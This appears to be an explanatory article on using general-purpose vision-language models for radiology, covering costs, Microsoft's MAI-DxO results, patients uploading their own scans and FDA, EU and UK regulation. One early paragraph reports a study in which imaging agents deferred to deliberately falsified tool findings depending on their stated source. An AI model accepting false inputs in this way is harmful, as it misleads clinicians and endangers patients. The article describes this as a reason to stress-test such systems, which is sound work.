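
The fee for using a model may be a small part of the total cost. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that running OpenAI's o3 cost about 15 cents per text-only case. At that price, 100,000 cases would cost $15,000, probably less than a hospital would spend on staff to test and monitor the system. Images and newer models could cost more.

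A hospital has the most control over a model it runs on site, and that model doesn't have to be a medical one. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model with downloadable weights. It solved 30 of 47 diagnostic cases, as many as a reasoning version of GPT-4o. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and the result doesn't show how well either model reads images. According to the study, open models are easier to customise, cost less and can help a hospital meet privacy rules. But a hospital that runs its own model must install updates and fix problems itself.

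Specialist tools can make up for a general-purpose model's weaknesses in measuring and outlining, but they add another source of error. If a tool is right 95% of the time and the general-purpose model passes on its result correctly 95% of the time, the doctor receives a correct result about 90% of the time.

The general-purpose model may also accept false results from a faulty tool. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave AI agents false findings after they had stated a view. How much they deferred to a finding depended on its stated source, although the researchers warn that their comparison of sources was less well controlled than an earlier one with human readers. In that experiment, wrong advice made people less accurate whether or not it was labeled as coming from AI. A hospital should therefore test the whole system with deliberately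 wrong tool results and record what the model concluded before it received them.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is an example of what software can add to a general-purpose model. One language model plays a panel of five doctors, who keep a ranked list of likely diagnoses, choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, watch the costs and check the plan for errors. The panel then decides whether to ask the patient a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

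The evaluation used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a two- or three-sentence summary, and a second language model revealed further findings only on request. If MAI-DxO ordered a test that was not in the original case, the second model made up a plausible result. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

*Science* published the latest results for Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that MAI-DxO solved 83% of the difficult cases. Doctors solved 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

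Most of the lead over doctors seems to come from the underlying general-purpose model. In the 2025 version of the study, o3 alone solved 78.6% of the difficult cases, with tests costing an average of $7,850 per case. With the orchestrator, it solved 81.9% at an average of $4,735. The gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the saving was substantial. In one case, o3 alone suggested a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and gave the wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrated version's questions revealed that the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

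This test provides little evidence about how well a system reads images, because the 2025 version supplied scan results as text and MAI-DxO used no specialist image tools. None of the difficult cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. The doctors were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. The study did not compare the system with specialist teams or measure whether patients did better.

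Some of this may change. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft will next work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test how well MAI-DxO prioritises patients in emergency waiting rooms. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with it, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'. Microsoft has not given a start date.

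### Patients who upload their own scans

Patients can also use general-purpose models without a clinic. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and Google's 2025 terms for developers using Gemini prohibited clinical use. These rules don't stop a patient from uploading an MRI scan to a chatbot.

Independent tests suggest that patients should not rely on a chatbot's answer. Even Gemini 3 Pro did far worse than radiologists on RadLE's difficult cases. On ordinary chest X-rays, GPT-5.4 usually missed fluid in the lungs, which could falsely reassure a patient, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often reported fluid that wasn't there, which could cause needless alarm.

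Patients who use these models themselves may get worse answers than these tests suggest. They might photograph a screen, or upload one slice of a CT scan and leave out the slice that shows the disease. No radiologist checks the answer before the patient reads it.

A chatbot is probably more useful for explaining a radiologist's written report. In Yao and colleagues' test, GPT-5 did much better when it received a radiologist's summary of the images. Patients should remove their names and other identifying details before sharing a report with a chatbot.

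### The case for general-purpose models

A small hospital cannot buy and maintain a separate tool for every disease and type of scan. A general-purpose model can attempt all of these tasks, including rare ones that have no dedicated tool. The hospital still has to test each important use, but it can review the model's security, connect it to hospital records and do much of the staff training just once.

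General-purpose models also improve quickly, as their scores on RadLE show. Nori and colleagues argue that a system like MAI-DxO, which works with models from several companies, saves hospitals from keeping up with each new release. Switching models can still change the answers, so a hospital would need to repeat its tests.

The case for relying on a general-purpose model is strongest where no specialist is available. ChatGPT seems worse than dedicated software at finding bleeding in the brain, but in one study it still found about nine in 10 bleeds. If a clinic has neither the software nor anyone who can read the scans, finding that many could save lives, provided patients can reach treatment and false alarms don't use up the ambulances and hospital beds they need.

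## How do regulators assess a model that was not built for medicine?

Regulators assess the finished medical product, not the model inside it. A general-purpose VLM has no medical purpose until a company gives it one. The company then normally has to prove that its product is safe and works, and neither calling the model "medical" nor a high benchmark score proves that. The FDA, the US regulator, does not appear to have authorised any product in which a VLM drafts radiology reports, and it is still working out how to test one.

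### One model, several products

Suppose a small company buys access to a general-purpose VLM over the internet. Its software sends each chest X-ray to the model with a fixed prompt and shows the reply as a draft report to a radiologist, who corrects and signs it.

Medical device law in the US, the EU and the UK starts from a product's intended use, which is the medical purpose its maker claims for it in the instructions, label and advertising. For example, a company may claim that its software helps radiologists report chest X-rays, while the developer of the underlying model makes no such claim. According to an FDA document, these underlying models, often called foundation models, "may not themselves be medical devices", although products rely on them and they change quickly.

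The same model could therefore end up in products that the law treats very differently:

| Product built on the model | Intended use | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies up a radiologist's dictated notes | Paperwork | Possibly not a device |
| Drafts reports from chest X-rays | Helping radiologists find and describe disease | A device |
| Moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung up the queue | Triage | A device, of a type the FDA already regulates |
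| Tells patients what their own X-rays show | Diagnosis without a doctor | A device, probably with a higher risk |

The manufacturer is normally the company that sells the finished product under its own name. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, even if another company made the model. That manufacturer is therefore responsible for a model whose training data it has probably never seen. The model's developer would become a manufacturer too if it advertised the model for reading X-rays.

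Building on a medical VLM such as MedGemma would not change this, and the company would still need its own authorisation.

### Why reading the image matters in US law

US law counts software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. Congress excluded some types of software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), one exclusion covers software that gives health professionals recommendations and lets them independently review the basis.

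This decision-support exclusion does not apply to software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, so the X-ray drafting tool is a device no matter how carefully the radiologist checks each draft. A text-only product that answers doctors' questions might qualify for the exclusion, even if it runs on the same model.

Regulators might not review a product if its model never processes an image. For example, a radiologist could look at an X-ray, type "small left pleural effusion" and ask the model to write that up. A badly written report could still mislead another doctor.

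The FDA updated its guidance on decision support in 2026. *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, describes most of the changes as tighter definitions and new examples. The Congressional Research Service calls the FDA's recent approach somewhat deregulatory in certain cases. The FDA cannot remove the condition about images through guidance, because Congress wrote it into the law, but it can choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk products.

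### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). The company would probably use one of three routes:

- A 510(k) submission has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA compares their intended use, technology and performance.
- A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk.
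- Premarket approval is for Class III devices and requires clinical evidence.

The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of which came through the 510(k) route. Existing chest X-ray software may mark suspicious spots or flag urgent cases, but writing a whole report is a broader task, so the company may have no suitable predicate for a 510(k) submission for its drafting tool. The De Novo route seems more likely. Once the FDA had authorised one such tool, competitors could use it as their predicate.

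Under the 510(k) route, a new product that performs about as well as its predicate can reach the market without a trial showing that patients benefit, so authorisation alone does not show that they do.

Some in the industry want even less review for established types of radiology software. In February 2026, the American College of Radiology (2026) commented on a petition to exempt several types of detection and triage software from the 510(k) requirement. If the FDA granted the exemption, hospitals would have to do more of the checking.

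### Has the FDA authorised a VLM?

The Congressional Research Service found no authorised device that used generative AI as of June 2026. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used it "in a regulated way". However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for medical decisions.

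The disagreement may be about what counts as a generative AI device. UpDoc's medical decisions come from fixed rules, which reviewers can test like ordinary software. The X-ray tool can't easily use this design, because its medical output is the model's free text. Either way, UpDoc is not an example of a VLM reading medical images.

The table shows the closest products and how far each had got.

| Product | What it does | FDA status |
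|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Talks to patients, with a fixed medical protocol | Cleared, December 2025 |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays | Cleared, September 2026 |
| RecovryAI | Generative AI for patients | Breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |

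DeepHealth's software is built on a foundation model and detects collapsed lungs, lung nodules and other findings (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). But *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) classes it as computer-aided detection, which is a much narrower job than writing a report. A company can train a large general model, then sell a product that gives only a few kinds of output. Limiting the output makes the product easier to test but sacrifices the flexibility that makes VLMs attractive.

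Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read, the closest match to the small company's tool. A breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation.

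In a pilot study published by Harrison.ai, drafts cut reporting time by 49% (confidence interval 43 to 54%), about three times the saving in the two clinical studies by Huang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues. The company also reports that, across 14 important types of finding, its drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists working alone had missed.

The second figure is an upper limit on how many of those misses the drafts could prevent. If radiologists missed 100 abnormalities and 63 appeared in the drafts, the drafts would prevent all 63 misses only if radiologists accepted every one of those findings. The figure also leaves out false findings in the drafts, and abnormalities that radiologists would normally catch but might overlook if the draft omitted them. A reviewer would need to compare the final signed reports.

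### What evidence might the FDA want?

The FDA discussed generative AI at advisory committee meetings in November 2024 and November 2025. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

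The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. The first runs from giving information, through directing someone's actions, to acting without supervision. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The second scale measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. In an example cited by Innolitics, recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot, although both are advice.

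The X-ray tool gives information to a specialist who can check it, which lowers the risk, but a missed collapsed lung can still be fatal. In *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm WSGR notes that the same output may carry a different risk if it goes to a generalist instead of a specialist. The company might therefore need stronger evidence to sell the same software to emergency departments that have no radiologist at night.

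Testing every possible input is impractical for a model that accepts any image and any question, so the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach. This approach would test the final product as users receive it, "not the foundation model standing alone" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Before launch, benchmarking would test up to 10 skills, such as recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, measuring accurately and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Clinical confirmation would then test the product under more realistic conditions. The company could use older patient records, run the tool without letting its output affect care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every product.

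None of the 10 skills, as Innolitics lists them, specifically covers whether the model uses the image. This is a serious gap for VLMs because they can answer many image questions without the image. The FDA recognises that public benchmarks can leak into training data, and it would allow companies to design their own tests, so a company could add a test with the image removed.

Whether the X-ray tool passes could depend on what it is compared with. According to WSGR, the FDA is considering using a clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of typical clinicians as the comparator. In Lim and colleagues' study, reviewers found MedGemma's reports almost as acceptable as the radiologists', but the model missed most of the collapsed lungs visible on CT scans.

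The FDA recognises that it may sometimes be right to test the human and the AI together. For a drafting tool, this means comparing how radiologists perform with and without the drafts. The FDA also asks whether a tool should sometimes be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist. This could justify a weaker tool where no radiologist is available, but the manufacturer would have to limit its intended use to such places.

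Someone also has to decide how well a model must perform. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises the FDA for discussing tests without explaining how companies should set the requirements a product must meet. Lenz also points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do, and that the new terms could cause confusion.

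### Which updates need a new review?

The FDA traditionally reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally has to make a new submission.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer agree certain changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will test it and what result it must achieve. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025. The table shows how the rules might apply to the X-ray tool.

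| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A new screen layout that doesn't affect how radiologists use the drafts | No new submission |
| A reworded prompt that the plan covers | No new submission if it passes the agreed tests |
| The supplier replaces the model | New submission, unless the plan covers the replacement |
| The tool starts reading CT scans | New submission |
| Patients receive the drafts directly | New submission, possibly in a higher risk class |

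Even the prompt belongs in the plan, because rewording it can greatly change a model's accuracy.

The hardest case is when the supplier replaces the model, because it may do so without warning. The FDA has asked the public how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates, and has mentioned contracts and technical controls. A sensible contract would fix the model version and require notice before the supplier withdraws it.

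The tests also need a fixed baseline. Suppose the tool finds 90% of collapsed lungs at launch, and the plan allows each update to be up to two percentage points worse than the version before it. After five updates, sensitivity could be

90 − 5 × 2 = 80%

although every update passed. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this gradual decline. Innolitics describes a similar approach in the FDA's paper, which would retest a changed device on the same skills as before launch.

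### Less evidence before launch, more afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch if the manufacturer monitors the product more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since it sells regulatory services to such companies.

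Monitoring has a cost too, because real patients receive the product while it is being tested. Suppose the X-ray tool contributes to a serious error in 1% of 500 reports a day, and independent clinicians recheck 50 random reports a day. After six days, they will have checked 300, and the chance that they have found at least one error is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

By then, hospitals will have issued 3,000 reports, about 30 of them with serious errors. One error would probably not prove that something was wrong, so the real delay could be longer. Running the tool silently before launch would reveal many of its mistakes without exposing anyone to them.

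Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. The case for it is strongest when mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. A missed cancer is hard to notice or reverse because it may not come to light for months.

### The European Union

EU law defines the manufacturer and the intended purpose similarly, so the small company would again be responsible for the whole product. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A company whose drafts cover collapsed lungs would struggle to justify a class below IIb.

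An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess any product in Class IIa or above. A hospital that builds a similar tool for its own patients can avoid some of these requirements, but only under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes any AI medical device that a notified body must assess under device law. The X-ray tool would be in this group, so the company would have to manage risks, document its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the tool is accurate and secure. The notified body would check that the company meets these requirements as part of its usual assessment.

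An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices. Emergency patient triage is among the uses that the Act lists separately, which have the December 2027 date, so a company that adds triage to its tool should check whether the earlier date applies. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

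Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document each model, tell companies that build on it about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties don't require developers to show that a model can read an X-ray.

The small company could fine-tune the model without taking on the developer's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if

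computing power for the modification > ⅓ × computing power for the original training

Ordinary fine-tuning for radiology would fall far below this limit. The company would still be responsible for the finished tool.

The AI Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change control plans. If an AI system continues to learn after launch, changes that the company described in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. An unexpected replacement of the underlying model would be hard to fit into this rule.

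### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also regulates AI according to its intended purpose. Northern Ireland largely follows EU device law. Great Britain still uses older rules that put much software in the lowest risk class, where companies can declare their own products compliant. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes.

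In 2024, the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators examine difficult products together before approval. Taking part does not authorise a product. One of the programme's first projects was a Philips system that uses AI to write the summary section of radiology reports, which raises many of the same questions as the drafting tool. In September 2025, the MHRA also set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare, including how to monitor products that change after launch.

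The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot authorise devices, but its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models covers general-purpose VLMs directly. It divides responsibility among the model's developer, the provider that turns the model into a product or service, and the organisation that uses it. The WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess models and applications meant for healthcare, and that independent auditors check them after release and publish results for different groups of patients. This approach would put more responsibility on the model's developer than device law usually does.

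### Should regulators assess each use, assess the model once or license it?

Assessing a model separately for each use is the approach closest to current law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports testing specific tasks under defined conditions and opposes broad claims of "competency" in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It also warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories could encourage companies to design products to get around the rules.

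The comparative evidence supports testing a model separately for each use. Lingshu found most collapsed lungs when it answered yes-or-no questions in one study, but none when it wrote reports in another. A company can reasonably use benchmark results to choose a model, but those results don't prove that its drafting tool works. Switching to a medical VLM wouldn't prove it either, since some perform worse than the general-purpose models they were adapted from.

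Collecting separate evidence for every finding would be slow and expensive, because a radiologist may describe dozens of findings on chest X-rays and a VLM can attempt all of them. Some diseases are also too rare to provide enough cases. One compromise is to test the dangerous findings separately and judge the others by the overall quality of the VLM's reports.

Assessing the underlying model once could avoid some repetition. The FDA suggests a voluntary file in which a developer confidentially describes a model's design, training data, known medical failures and plans for updates. Manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. But the file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and manufacturers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective.

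This is a sensible way to divide the work. Only a model's developer can properly answer whether it was trained on a particular test set, and the developer needs to answer only once. Whether the X-ray tool misses collapsed lungs depends on the company's prompt, image processing and patients. The main weakness is that the file would be voluntary. Innolitics notes that the FDA recognises developers' "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

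A more ambitious idea is to license models somewhat as countries license doctors. Doctors study, pass exams, work under supervision and face later checks, but nobody tests them on every case they might see. Innolitics lists several papers that propose similar systems for AI, including a 2026 *JAMA* paper by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. A licence could cover a broad area of practice, which would suit a general-purpose model better than hundreds of narrow authorisations.

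An exam works for doctors partly because examiners know roughly what a good score implies. A doctor who can diagnose a difficult case from an X-ray can almost certainly tell when the X-ray is missing. Vision-language models have answered hard questions correctly while describing images they never received, so a high exam score is a much weaker guide to their other abilities. A supplier can also replace a licensed model overnight. A licensing system for models would therefore need to apply to a fixed version and include practical tests on images.

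Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* also reports that some experts question the FDA's legal authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the US, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a product that resembles both could fall under two systems. Al-Faruque's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (2025) reports that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market.

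The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could still take months or years. After the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took several years, and the agency set some of its policy through individual authorisations in the meantime. The first company to win authorisation for a report-drafting VLM may therefore influence the standard for later applicants.

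Responsibility for mistakes is also in dispute. Healthcare provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best able to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable for faults in the X-ray tool itself, which a radiologist cannot inspect. A hospital would still have to make sure that its staff use the tool for its intended purpose and have enough time to check the drafts.
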